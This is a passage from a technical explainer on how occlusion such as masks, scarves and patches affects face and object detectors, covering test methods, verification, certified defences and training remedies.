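Florez-Zela also found that this kind of scoring can make a weak detection's map seem accurate when it isn't. A weak detection starts with a low score, so its score stays low as pixels disappear, whether or not the map is accurate. For D-RISE, the correlation between the starting score and the result was 0.70 in one collection of street scenes and 0.82 in the other. Partly hidden pedestrians tend to have low scores, so their maps would seem more accurate than they are. Testers should compare only detections that start with similar scores.

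Removing pixels also brings back the problem that the covering itself can change the model's answer. Jain and colleagues tested ResNet-50 by removing the regions its own map ranked highest, then those other models' maps ranked highest, then regions chosen at random. The answers changed about equally fast each time, so the test couldn't distinguish a useful map from a random one.

### When a heat map looks right

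People tend to trust a heat map that highlights the object. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether classifiers with such maps behave better. They trained classifiers to recognise clothes pasted onto photographs. To the training pictures they added a coloured square, a type of background or an overall tint that usually matched the label, which the classifier could use as a shortcut. Some training methods penalised the classifier when its heat map highlighted areas outside the clothes. Another used pictures that showed only the clothes.

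Correcting the heat maps raised the share of their weight on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothes alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. The classifiers could therefore learn to produce better-looking maps while using much the same evidence.

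When the background shortcut was strongest, training on the clothes alone made ResNet-18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothes. But all six kinds of heat map tested became less faithful to the model's behaviour, judged by how its output changed when the researchers altered the highlighted pixels.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance directly by showing the classifier only the clothes, then only the shortcut, and subtracting its accuracy on the shortcut from its accuracy on the clothes. This covering test gave information about the classifier's behaviour that the heat maps did not. The pictures were small and artificial, and the models were classifiers rather than detectors, but the result is a good reason not to accept a detector just because its heat map is centred on the face.

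### From a map to a real covering

A tester can start with a coarse occlusion map and repeat it with several fillings, such as grey, a blurred copy of the region and a colour taken from the object. A region that stands out with every filling is a much better candidate than one that stands out only with black. Placing the same square beside the object, where it covers no part of it, helps to show how much the square's presence alone affects the score. If the score falls by 0.30 with the square over the mouth and by 0.10 with it next to the cheek, up to a third of the first fall may be unrelated to hiding the mouth.

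The next step is to cover the main parts in combination, including those that seemed to make no difference when covered alone. If a face detector can work from either the eyes or the mouth, only covering both will show that it relies on them.

The tester should then photograph the same people with and without real scarves, masks and hands over the suspected region, keeping the camera and lighting the same. This compares each person only with themselves, as the deepfake study did with silent and talking clips. If a grey square over the mouth causes misses but a real scarf doesn't, the square may have exaggerated the weakness, or the scarf may happen to look enough like a lower face. Testing scarves in other colours and patterns would help show which.

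## Testing detectors with coverings they have not seen

An ordinary test set comes from the same collection as the training pictures, so it has the same gaps. If one face in a hundred in that collection wears a mask, roughly one in a hundred test faces will too. A detector that finds every face except the masked ones will still find about 99% of the test faces, and testing it on ten times as many pictures from the same source will give about the same result.

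To expose the fault, testers need coverings that were rare or absent in training. They can draw coverings on existing pictures, collect photographs of people with real coverings, dress volunteers, or use a computer to search for the covering that reduces detection the most.

### Drawn coverings

The easiest method is to draw the covering onto existing photographs. *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection* reports a test of seven ready-made detectors on WIDER FACE, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with the lower half of every face blacked out. None had trained on such pictures, so none could have learned to treat a black rectangle as a sign of a face. The best scores were 84% on the easy pictures, 80% on the medium and 59% on the hard. When faces are uncovered, the detector RetinaFace scores above 90% on all three.

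The rectangles lowered every detector's score, yet on all three sets the seven detectors finished in the same order as they had with bare faces. A buyer could have picked the best of them from the ordinary test and still had no idea how much worse it would do on covered faces. (With NIST's recognisers, even the choice could have gone wrong.)

The test lacks a control with the upper half of the same faces blacked out, so the drop may come from losing half the face rather than the lower half in particular. The test also used only one size of covering. Two detectors might each find 90% of faces when a black band hides the lowest third, but when it hides the lowest half, one might find 85% and the other 40%. A graded test extends the band upward in small steps and records when the detector stops finding each face. The tester can then repeat it with the band elsewhere on the face or in other colours,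 changing one thing at a time.

Software that must find a face before drawing a mask on it skips the faces it can't find, which are often the hard ones. The WIDER FACE test avoided this problem by using the hand-drawn boxes that come with the collection, but the lower half of an upright box doesn't line up with the lower half of a tilted head.

Testers can draw coverings other than black rectangles. *Delving into High-Quality Synthetic Face Occlusion Segmentation Datasets* (Voo, Jiang and Loy, 2022) describes two programs that paste things over faces. One uses cut-outs of 128 everyday objects and 200 hands, blurs their edges and can match the hands' colour to the face. The other uses random shapes with random textures, about 30% of them slightly transparent. Voo, Jiang and Loy built the programs to train software that marks which pixels belong to a face, but a tester could use them to check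 that a result doesn't depend on one fill colour. Even a well-blended hand casts no shadow and doesn't push the cheek out of shape, so a drawn covering can't establish how a detector will handle a real one.

### Photographs of covered faces

Picture collections with real coverings include natural shadows and awkward poses, but nobody chose which parts were covered. MAFA, one of the best known, has 34,806 faces labelled as masked, some of which are behind hands or other objects. Another collection, RMFRD, has 95,000 pictures, but only 5,000 show masks, and these are of 525 people.

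Researchers also disagree about what counts as covered. Voo and colleagues say that some faces in COFW, a widely used collection of "occluded faces in the wild", do not count as covered under their definition. They treat clear glasses as a covering but not a moustache, and had to redraw COFW's labels to match. Two papers that report results on "occluded faces" can therefore be measuring different things.

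The way researchers gather pictures can also hide a detector's failures. Voo and colleagues collected 550 photographs of covered faces and used dlib, a free software library, to find and straighten each face. It failed on about 265 of them, so they cropped those by hand. If they had discarded those pictures instead, dlib would have scored 100% on the finished collection rather than about 52%. They also made a second set of 270 pictures, mostly from dlib's failures, which would be unfair to dlib if somebody used it to compare detectors.

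Testers often group pedestrians and other objects by how much of each is visible. This can put a man hidden below the waist by a parked car in the same group as a woman hidden above the waist by an umbrella, although a detector that relies on heads would find only the man. Heavily hidden people also tend to be small and far away, or in a crowd, which can also make them harder to detect. To measure the effect of the covering, testers should record which part is hidden and compare each group with fully visible people of about the same size.

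### Real people, real coverings

In a physical trial, the tester chooses the covering and the camera records its real effects. The trial needs at least three conditions. For a scarf, these could be a bare face, the scarf over the mouth, and the same scarf around the neck. The last is a control, because it puts the scarf in the picture without hiding the face. If the trial is testing a printed pattern, the control should be a plain scarf over the mouth. The study of reflective strips on pedestrians had a good control of this kind.

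It also needs enough repeats, and "enough" is more than most people expect. Suppose a detector finds a masked face in all 20 of 20 independent trials. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So a perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with missing about one masked face in seven.

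| Trials, all without a miss | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the detector misses one face in the 20 trials, the limit rises to about 22%.

The trials have to be independent, so frames from a single video can't be counted as separate trials. Twenty separate walks by the same volunteer give some evidence of how well the detector works on that volunteer, but little evidence of how well it works on others.

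### An official test for cars

Carmakers now face an official test with coverings. Euro NCAP, the body behind Europe's star ratings for car safety, checks whether a new car notices that its driver is looking away or falling asleep. Most such systems watch the driver's face with a camera. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a system can earn points only if it meets all of these requirements, among others:

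| What covers the face or blocks the view | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Face mask | Work |
| Clear glasses, even with thick rims | Work |
| Beard, short or long | Work |
| Dark sunglasses | Tell the driver if it stops working |
| Hat or cap | Tell the driver if it stops working |
| Long fringe over the eyes | Tell the driver if it stops working |
| Thick eyelash make-up | Tell the driver if it stops working |
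| One hand at the top of the steering wheel | Tell the driver if it stops working |

These systems mainly need the eyes and the direction of the head, so it is reasonable to require that a mask not affect them. For coverings near the eyes, the system may fail as long as it notifies the driver within ten seconds, which seems sensible because a driver who knows the monitor is off won't rely on it. As worded, though, this rule applies only when the system stops working entirely. Dark glasses might hide the eyes but still let the system follow the head, and Euro NCAP calls a system in that state "degraded", not "non-functional".

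"Dark" here means that the lenses let through less than 15% of the light the camera uses. Many in-car cameras use infrared, so glasses that look black to a passenger may be clear to the camera.

The laboratory then spot-checks the carmaker's claims. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the driver does each warning or intervention test wearing one accessory, picked at random from four: a baseball cap, a close-fitting brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a blue medical mask over the nose and mouth. The brimless hat must not cover any main facial feature, so it would make a good control. But the procedure doesn't require repeating each test with a different accessory or with none. A car that fails to warn a masked driver looking at the glovebox might also have failed with a bare-faced driver, so the tests can't measure the mask's effect, though they are adequate for deciding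 whether a car passes.

Choosing accessories at random can also leave some untested. The laboratory runs at most eight intervention tests for distraction. If each accessory is equally likely in each test, the chance that none of the eight involves a mask is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. The separate warning tests make it less likely that the mask is never tested.

The number of repeats is small. When the laboratory itself has to measure how early the car's safety systems react, it averages at least three runs, but other checks take a single run. A carmaker that fails an intervention test can argue for a repeat, and if Euro NCAP agrees, the car must pass twice more. A system that works 80% of the time would pass a single test with a probability of 0.80. If Euro NCAP always granted the repeat, this would rise to

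0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80² ≈ 0.93

Much of the evidence comes from the carmaker's own dossier. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests 43 test cases for each covering, which sounds a lot. But it suggests only two people for each of three bands of skin tone, and 43 tests on a few people aren't 43 independent trials. The results form asks for detection rates by type of distraction, averaged over people and over the places they look, with no separate figure for each covering. Suppose a system detects 95% of distractions with a bare face, with a mask and with a hat, but 35% when long hair hides the eyes. With equal numbers of each, the average is 80%, exactly the value the guidance gives for most long distractions. (Euro NCAP notes that its suggested values are not pass marks.)

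### People with a free hand

Carmakers can tune their cars to a test once they know what it contains. A Euro NCAP representative told Auto Express that everyone knows the formula for five stars, and that from 2026 its testers may vary the scenarios they use for driver-assistance systems.

A bigger step is to give people a goal and let them work out how to reach it. Marines worked this way in the Squad X trial, as did the product designers whom Petrelli and colleagues asked for disguises. This can produce coverings that an engineer would be unlikely to list, such as a cardboard box.

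An open-ended trial is useful for finding failures but not for measuring how common they are. People remember the tricks that worked better than the ones that didn't, so the organisers should record every attempt. They should also have the same people approach the detector normally, for comparison. Any trick that works can then be tested in an ordinary trial, with a control and repeats.

### Searching for the worst covering

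Software can test a detector on many more altered pictures than people can. Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana presented an early tool for this, DeepXplore, in 2017. It ran several networks trained for the same job and altered a picture, for instance by adding small black rectangles, until the networks disagreed. Nobody had to label the altered pictures, because a disagreement means that at least one network is wrong. But if all the networks learned to rely on the mouth, they will all miss a masked face, and DeepXplore will not find the error because they agree.

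DeepXplore also tried to activate as many of each network's neurons as possible, on the theory that an idle neuron is like an untested line of code. Cheng and colleagues object that the activity of a single neuron usually has little to do with the network's answer. They suggest counting the conditions in the test pictures instead. There are too many combinations to test them all, so they count pairs of conditions.

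Five coverings, three levels of light, four head angles and three distances make 180 combinations, but 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of conditions, such as a scarf with dim light or a scarf with a turned head. Twenty is the minimum, because there are 20 pairs of covering and head angle and each test includes only one of them. A detector that fails only when a scarf, dim light and a turned head occur together could still pass all 20 tests. Some pairs may also appear only once, and a single test is not enough to estimate a miss rate.

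For the position of a covering on one picture, it's sometimes possible to try everything. Lay a grid of 7 by 7 cells over a face. A rectangle made of whole cells has a left and a right edge, chosen from eight vertical lines, and a top and a bottom edge, chosen from eight horizontal ones. There are 28 ways to choose two lines out of eight, so the number of rectangles is

28 × 28 = 784

A detector that handles 100 pictures a second can process all 784 covered pictures in about eight seconds. The tester should first limit the size of the covering, because the largest one hides the whole face, and missing a fully hidden face doesn't show a weakness in the detector.

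If the covering can be any set of cells, connected or not, each of the 49 cells is either covered or uncovered:

2⁴⁹ ≈ 563,000,000,000,000

At the same speed this would take about 178,000 years, so testers take shortcuts. One is to find the most damaging cell to cover, keep it covered, look for the next most damaging one, and so on. Choosing five cells this way takes only 235 runs. But on a detector that can work from either the eyes or the mouth, this search misses the same failures as an occlusion map made one cell at a time.

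If a search of this kind finds a covering that causes a miss, the tester has a real example to work with. Such a covering may still exist if the search finds none, because even the full search of 784 rectangles tests only one picture, one fill colour and edges that lie exactly on the grid.

### Proving that no covering works

Formal verification aims to close those gaps by proving a result for every covering of some kind, including untested ones. In *OccRob*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe what they believe was the first such method for coverings. For a given picture and rectangle size, it either proves that a classifier gives the same label wherever the rectangle is placed or produces a covered picture that changes the label.

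Guo and colleagues make the covering part of the network by adding a few layers in front of the classifier. These layers take the position and size of the rectangle as input and output the covered picture. An existing verification program then checks whether any allowed position leads to a different label.

A covering can sit between pixels. In one example, a picture has four pixels, with brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row. A black covering the size of one pixel, placed on the top right pixel, changes its brightness from 0.6 to 0. If the covering slides down by half a pixel, it half covers both pixels on the right, and their brightnesses become 0.3 and 0.36. A search on a grid of whole-pixel positions would never try this one.

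Guo and colleagues tested six small networks, with 70 to 1,300 ReLU neurons (a common type), on handwritten digits and traffic signs. The rectangles ranged from 1 by 1 to 10 by 10 pixels. In one test, each pixel inside the rectangle could change separately by a limited amount. With 2-by-2 squares and changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, 28 of 30 digits were safe. With 5-by-5 squares and changes of up to 40%, only eight were safe, although such a square covers about 3% of the picture. A proof for one picture took a few minutes on a 32-core computer.

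Those proofs apply to one picture at a time. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) addresses the question for all possible inputs and defines a covering as a square of pixels set to zero.

Networks in real use are far larger, and scaling up to them is unlikely to be easy. Guo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even when the covering is a single colour. So no known method is fast in every case, and computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

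Simpler networks can be easier. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, study networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1. With a plain covering in a fixed position, the input to a neuron in the first layer depends on the covering's shade c in a straight line:

z = m × c + q

where m and q are fixed numbers. Such a neuron can switch its output at most once as the shade changes, at c = −q/m. Between those switching points nothing in the network changes, however deep it is. With 100 neurons in the first layer there are at most 100 switching points and 101 ranges between them. Testing each point and one shade from each range takes 201 runs and settles the matter for every shade. For all 784 rectangles on the 7-by-7 grid that comes to 157,584 runs, or about 26 minutes at 100 a second.

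This works only for a plain covering. Goyal and Dutta prove that the problem is NP-complete for these networks too when each covered pixel can take its own value. Their proof uses a covering over the whole picture, so it is weaker evidence about small patches. Still, this is another way in which a blank card is easier to deal with than a computed pattern.

*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test networks against patterned patches without checking each position separately. The method tests a slightly larger set of changes than the attacker can actually make, so a network that withstands the larger set also withstands the real one. It verified 91 of 100 digit pictures on a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, compared with at most 70 for older methods.

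The 91% figure applies to one chosen wrong label and to an attacker who could alter only a four-pixel group, by a total of at most 0.10. A black sticker over four white pixels is a change of 2 on the same scale, 20 times the limit, so the result applies to faint patterns and not to hidden parts. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small pictures and simple networks, and that their fixed groups of pixels may not match the shape of a real patch.

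Other methods allow more natural shapes. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) considers a stop sign with a bright triangle on it, similar to a patch of sunlight. Its method certifies a share of the possible brightness patterns within the triangle, rather than giving a single yes or no, and this share grows as the program runs longer.

All of this concerns classifiers. A detector is harder to verify because it outputs many boxes, and a proof must also cover their positions. *VerifIoU* (2024) gives a method for proving that a single box around an airport runway still overlaps the right area well enough after small changes to the picture. It leaves YOLO-type detectors, and the step that merges overlapping boxes, to future work.

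A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) comes closer to ruling out a miss. Programs have to prove that, after small changes to the picture, at least one box still reports the object with a score above the threshold. These are changes to the picture in general, not coverings. To make the task manageable, the organisers accepted a version of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network inside and pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The original normally takes pictures of 416 by 416, which have 64 times as many pixels.

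Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem, and they had to tighten the competition's rules on rounding. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds every number, so a borderline case can come out differently on different machines. So nobody can yet prove that a scarf won't make a face detector in a real camera miss a face, and testers have to rely on trials.

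### What to write down

Readers can use a trial's result only if they know the threshold and how many false alarms the detector gave at that setting. The report should also name the stage that failed, because each fault needs a different repair. If a gate didn't open, the camera may have taken no picture, the detector may have missed the face, or the recogniser may have given the right person too low a score. If the tester can see only the final outcome, the report should say so.

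The description of the covering should include its size, colour and material, and which parts of the face it hid, in enough detail for somebody else to make it. The control result should appear next to the result for the covering. An entry might read: "The threshold was 0.70, with one false alarm per 20 frames. The detector missed 18 of 100 people when they wore a plain blue scarf over the mouth and nose, two when they wore the same scarf around the neck, and one when they wore no scarf. The camera took a usable picture every time."

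Results by group, such as age or skin tone, should include the number of people as well as the percentage. If a group in that trial had eight people and the detector found all of them, its true miss rate for people like them could still be as high as 31%.

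## Making detectors depend less on one region

A developer who finds that a detector misses people with covered mouths can retrain it to make better use of the rest of the face, or keep the detector and build a system around it that identifies covered faces and handles them differently.

### Covering parts of the training pictures

The easiest remedy is to cover a random part of each training picture and keep its label. Three versions became popular from 2017. Cutout places a plain square over part of the picture, Random Erasing uses rectangles of varying size and fill, and Hide-and-Seek divides the picture into a grid and hides some of the cells. The covering happens only during training, so the detector runs as fast as before.

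The two-cue classifier shows why this should work. Trained only on bare faces, it relied almost entirely on the mouth. Training on pictures with the mouth hidden keeps increasing the weight it gives the eyes, and the error signal on those pictures falls to 0.076 only when the eyes contribute 2.5 to the total. If the training pictures sometimes hide the eyes too, each part could end up contributing 2.5.

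| Visible parts | Confidence, trained on bare faces | Confidence, equal contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Mouth only | 0.991 | 0.924 |
| Eyes only | 0.573 | 0.924 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier now detects the face whichever part is covered, and its confidence scores for uncovered faces are as high as before.

Training real networks on covered pictures slightly lowers their accuracy on uncovered ones. Cen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Augmentation for Occluded Image Classification*, pasted 30 cut-out objects onto photographs from 900 classes, covering 10% or 20% of each picture. A classifier trained only on uncovered pictures got 74.7% of the uncovered test pictures right and 40.0% of the covered ones. Adding covered versions of just 50 photographs to its training raised its accuracy on covered pictures to 46.0% and lowered its accuracy on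 uncovered ones to 74.4%. On a smaller collection with 101 classes, the same step raised accuracy on covered pictures by 18 percentage points and lowered it on uncovered ones by 1.8.

Cen and colleagues then reused the same 50 photographs. They subtracted the numbers the network computed for an uncovered picture from those for its covered version to get a rough description of the covering. They added this difference to the numbers for other pictures, which gave the network examples of the covering on all 900 classes. Accuracy rose to 55.1% on covered pictures and did not fall on uncovered ones.

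Their test on faces suggests one way that covered training pictures can backfire. Only ten of the 100 people in the training set appeared in sunglasses or scarves. With ordinary training, the recogniser identified 72.1% of faces in sunglasses, compared with 98.0% when the team spread the coverings' effects over everyone. The first recogniser may have learned to treat sunglasses as a sign of those ten people. This can't be the whole explanation, because scarves should have caused the same trouble, yet it identified 96.9% of faces in scarves. A face detector could make a similar mistake if its developer covered only faces with black rectangles, since a rectangle would then be good evidence of a face. To avoid this, the developer would need to put rectangles on the background too.

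### Making each part of the face decide alone

Grid loss leaves the training pictures as they are and changes how training measures the error. Opitz, Waltner and colleagues (2016), in *Grid Loss*, divided the last layer of a face detector's features into small blocks. Each block had to tell faces from background by itself, as well as together with the others. For N blocks, the training error on one candidate box is

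max(0, 1 − y × s) + Σ max(0, 1/N − y × sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the score from block i, s is the sum of all the block scores, and y is 1 for a face and −1 for background.

Suppose there are two blocks, and on one face the mouth block scores 0.9 and the eye block 0.1. The total is 1.0, so the first term, which depends on the total, is zero and ordinary training would have nothing left to correct. Grid loss directly counters this gradient starvation. The eye block is 0.4 short of its required 0.5, so grid loss keeps training it to score higher and leaves the mouth block alone.

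Opitz and colleagues tested the method on COFW, the collection of partly covered faces. They counted a face as heavily covered if at least 30% of its marked points were hidden. To compare the two detectors fairly, they set both thresholds to give one false alarm per ten pictures on a separate collection with more varied backgrounds.

| Faces | Found with ordinary training | Found with grid loss |
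|---|---|---|
| 329 heavily covered | 90.9% | 97.9% |
| 1,523 less covered | 98.2% | 99.8% |

With grid loss, misses fell from about 30 to 7 among the heavily covered faces, and from about 27 to 3 among the rest. The second drop is proportionally larger, so grid loss seems to have improved the detector in general, as well as making it more tolerant of coverings. On another collection, the advantage of grid loss grew from 3.2 to 10.2 percentage points as the training set shrank, which also suggests a general benefit.

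Grid loss adds no computation when the detector runs, because the block scores add up to an ordinary total. However, this detector had only two convolutional layers, so each block depended mainly on its own part of the picture. In the vision transformers that Aniraj and colleagues studied, the numbers computed at the eyes also contain information about the mouth. A block at the eyes could meet its training target by using that information, and a mask over the mouth might still disable it.

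### Models that expect something in front

A part-based model with switches can leave a hidden mouth out of its total, but it may not be able to tell whether the mouth is hidden or just hard to see in poor light. Ghiasi and Fowlkes (2015), in *Occlusion Coherence*, used the fact that real coverings hide neighbouring points together. A scarf that hides the chin will often hide the lower lip too, but coverings rarely hide every second point along the jaw.

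One face model has 68 facial points, which could be hidden or visible in 2⁶⁸ combinations. But it allows only four patterns for each part of the face, typically fully visible, fully hidden and two that are half hidden. It learns during training which patterns tend to occur together in neighbouring parts.

Ghiasi and Fowlkes did not need photographs of covered faces to train the model. Eight times for each training face, they picked a random position, divided the picture into quarters around it, and marked every facial point in one quarter as hidden. They didn't have to draw anything over the face, because the model gives a hidden point a value of zero whatever is in front of it.

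The test set had 766 faces, 430 of them partly covered. The new model did much better than older part-based models on the covered faces and about equally well on the visible ones. One of the older models, which used a cascade for speed, could find nearly all the visible faces but no more than about 60% of the covered ones, even at its loosest setting. The new model took about ten seconds per picture, though, roughly 100 times as long as other programs needed to locate the same facial points.

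Ghiasi and Fowlkes argue that a program should infer a covering from signs of the covering itself, such as its edge, and not only from the lack of a mouth. Their model doesn't yet do this, since it encodes which shapes are plausible but doesn't detect the scarf itself. Later compositional networks come closer. At each place in the picture, they compare how well a model of the object and a separate model of coverings fit what is there, and use the one that fits better.

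### Training on the most damaging covering

Random coverings often land on the forehead or the background, where they do little to reduce the detector's reliance on the mouth. For each training picture, a developer can instead find the covering that lowers the detector's score most, and train on the picture with that covering. If the face is divided into 7 by 7 cells, a square of 3 by 3 cells has 25 possible positions, so the search takes 25 extra runs of the detector per picture.

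Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use a faster search for image classifiers. For a picture of a goose, their program picks a similar bird, such as a coot, and looks for the regions whose removal most shifts the classifier's answer from "goose" towards "coot". It builds this set one region at a time instead of trying every combination. It then fills those regions with a mixture of blurred detail and average colour to weaken them, and trains the classifier on the altered picture, still labelled "goose". Training took 1.54 times as long as usual.

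The table shows the results for CLIP, a widely used vision model. The team trained only the model's last step.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 31.6% |
| With decisive regions removed | 72.4% | 34.8% |
| With decisive regions removed and the special filling | 77.1% | 49.7% |

Most of the gain came when the filling was added. The comparison doesn't include the same filling in randomly chosen regions, so it doesn't measure how much finding the decisive region matters. For another network, ResNet-101, the full method barely changed accuracy on photographs and raised it by 1.6 points on renditions.

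These tests used drawings, sketches and degraded photographs, not partly covered objects, so they are only indirect evidence that the method would help with masks. The program also discards any altered picture that the classifier gets wrong. This avoids training on pictures with no goose left in them, but it also removes the clearest examples of the fault. A developer fixing missed masked faces would probably want to keep those examples whenever a person can still see the face.

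### Guarantees against a patch

Training makes misses less likely but can't rule them out. Certified defences are designed to prove that no patch within certain limits can hide an object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does this with an ordinary detector and no retraining.

One program draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector, then does the same with the other side. If the picture contains a patch, any line that doesn't cross it gives one masked picture without the patch, whatever the patch's shape or position. The program keeps boxes found in the masked pictures if they don't duplicate a box from the full picture, and merges those that overlap. With ten lines in each direction, this takes 41 runs per picture, including one on the full picture. A detector that normally handles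 100 pictures a second would then handle between two and three.

Each proof covers one object in one picture and a single patch of a stated size, such as a square covering 1% of the picture. If the proof succeeds, the program will report a correctly labelled box that covers more than a chosen share of the object, whatever the patch looks like. The box may be much too large, which is a bigger problem for a robot that has to pick something up than for a car that has to stop. An earlier defence could certify only about 30% of the objects in one standard collection and 10% in another, even with the patch far from the object. Xiang and colleagues certified two to six times as many, and lost only about 1% of performance on pictures without a patch. PatchCleanser, a related defence for classifiers, also masks the picture in many positions, and uses a second round of masking to decide which answer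 to trust.

A limit of 1% of the picture is small for a real covering. In a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, 1% is a square about 55 pixels wide. A mask over the lower half of a nearby face, 150 pixels wide and 200 high, takes up almost 5%. If the face is distant and measures only 40 by 50 pixels, a 1% patch could hide all of it, in which case no defence can help.

These defences are also much less effective against plain coverings than against computed patterns. Blacking out the patch removes the pattern's effect, but the detector must still find the object from what is left. If it can't find a face without the mouth, it won't find one in a half-picture that leaves the mouth out, and the proof fails. A developer would still need to train the detector to use the eyes.

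### Coverings left out of training

One objection to training detectors on covered examples is that they will still fail on kinds of covering they haven't seen. A detector trained on masks and scarves may still miss a face behind a hand or a paper fan.

Cen and colleagues tested whether their method still helped with new coverings by using ten of their cut-out objects in training and the other 20 in the test. It scored 46.9%, compared with 55.1% when training had included all 30. The classifier trained without any coverings had scored 40.0%, so the gain fell from about 15 points to 7. The comparison is rough because the test pictures differed and training used fewer objects. The new objects also belonged to the same categories as the old ones, so the gain might be even smaller with completely unfamiliar coverings.

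Coverings in new positions reduced performance much less. On the smaller collection, training with large coverings only in the centre gave 64.5% on coverings of both sizes in all positions, compared with 65.6% for training on every size and position and 43.4% for training without coverings. Developers with limited time would therefore probably gain more from collecting different coverings than from moving the same ones around.

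The objection applies less to grid loss and to Ghiasi and Fowlkes's model, because neither learns what particular coverings look like. Ghiasi and Fowlkes trained their model with quarter-shaped coverings that resembled no real object, yet it did better on real covered faces.

### More false alarms

A detector that accepts a face without a mouth may also accept things that aren't faces. For example, a fence might have two dark knots that look like eyes, and plain wood where the mouth would be. In the two-cue classifier, its eyes cue is 0.5 and its mouth cue is −2. The version trained on bare faces gives the fence a confidence of 0.012, because the missing mouth counts heavily against it. The version in which both cues contribute equally gives it 0.5. If a leaf then hides the plain wood, so that the mouth cue is 0, the second version's confidence rises to 0.924 and it reports a face.

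Ghiasi and Fowlkes had to deal with this problem in training. They point out that a picture of a completely hidden face is no different from a picture without a face. If training punishes every false alarm equally, the model learns to avoid treating points as hidden, and it loses its tolerance for coverings. They therefore asked less of the model when it claimed that much of a face was hidden. In training, a real face should score at least 1, and a piece of background at most

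−(1 − m × δ)

where δ is the share of facial points the model takes to be hidden and m sets how lenient the rule is. With m at 0.5, the value they preferred, the limit is −1 when every point is supposedly visible, −0.75 when half are hidden and −0.5 when all are. Raising m makes the model better at noticing coverings, but it also lets background that resembles a mostly hidden face score closer to a real one.

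The correction for deepfake detectors had a similar drawback, since it reduced false alarms on silent people but let more fakes through. But detectors can sometimes become more tolerant of covered parts without raising more false alarms. A detector trained with grid loss found more covered faces at the same false alarm rate, presumably because it had learned to use additional evidence, which lowering the threshold doesn't provide.

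### Asking for another picture

At a passport gate, the simplest remedy may be to detect a scarf over the face and ask the traveller to lower it. ISO/IEC 29794-5 (2025), an international standard for checking face pictures, includes separate measures for visible eyes, a covered mouth and a covered face. This separation is useful because recognisers rely more on the eyes than on the mouth. ISO/IEC also warn that if a picture is checked only after the person has left, retaking it can require another appointment hours or days later.

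OFIQ is free software that carries out the standard's checks, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) leads its development. Carnap, Kurz and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Detection for Face Image Quality Assessment*, explain how to measure a covering. One program outlines the face from the eyebrows to the chin, and another marks which pixels show uncovered face. The result is

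covered share = covered area inside the outline / whole area inside the outline

On 507 photographs, OFIQ's estimate was off by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

The standard sets no thresholds, according to eu-LISA's *OFIQ*, a set of answers from the EU agency that runs large border databases, so someone still has to decide how much of a face may be covered. Carnap and colleagues worked out examples using photographs of 52 people, taken in good light with sunglasses, a hand or a sheet of paper over part of the face. To keep the false non-match rate at 5% or less with a strict recogniser threshold of 0.8, a system would have to reject pictures with about 24% or more of the face covered. With a looser threshold of 0.7, it could accept pictures with up to about 41% covered, but it would also let more impostors through.

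The software counts the frames of glasses as a covering, and it rated faces that met the passport rules as up to 14.6% covered. Clear glasses had no noticeable effect on the match scores, so a limit of 10% would turn some people away for wearing glasses without improving recognition. Carnap and colleagues suggest a limit of 15–20%, but this also lets small real coverings through. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, NIST's test of such software, that these checks shouldn't reject more pictures from one demographic group than from another.

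Checks of this kind can make a recogniser seem to serve people better than it does. BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* describes a common way to test them, by discarding the lowest-quality pictures and measuring how far the error rate falls. Suppose 50 of 1,000 travellers wear masks, and the recogniser fails on 20 of these and on five of the others, an error rate of 2.5%. If the system rejects all the masked pictures, the rate falls to about 0.5%, but 50 people now need a new picture or help from staff. An operator should count these people too, especially those who can't remove the covering for medical or religious reasons.

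Like a mask classifier, this software can't check a face that the detector has missed. A gate can add a light barrier, which senses a person whatever they are wearing. If the barrier senses someone but the detector finds no face, the gate can call for help. A street camera has no such check, and a person it misses won't be there for a second attempt.

### More frames and other sensors

The ISO standard covers only checks on single images, but a video camera gives the detector many frames to check. This helps when the covered part comes back into view, as when somebody lowers a hand or walks out from behind a post. The people who made the hat-camera videos used neighbouring frames this way.

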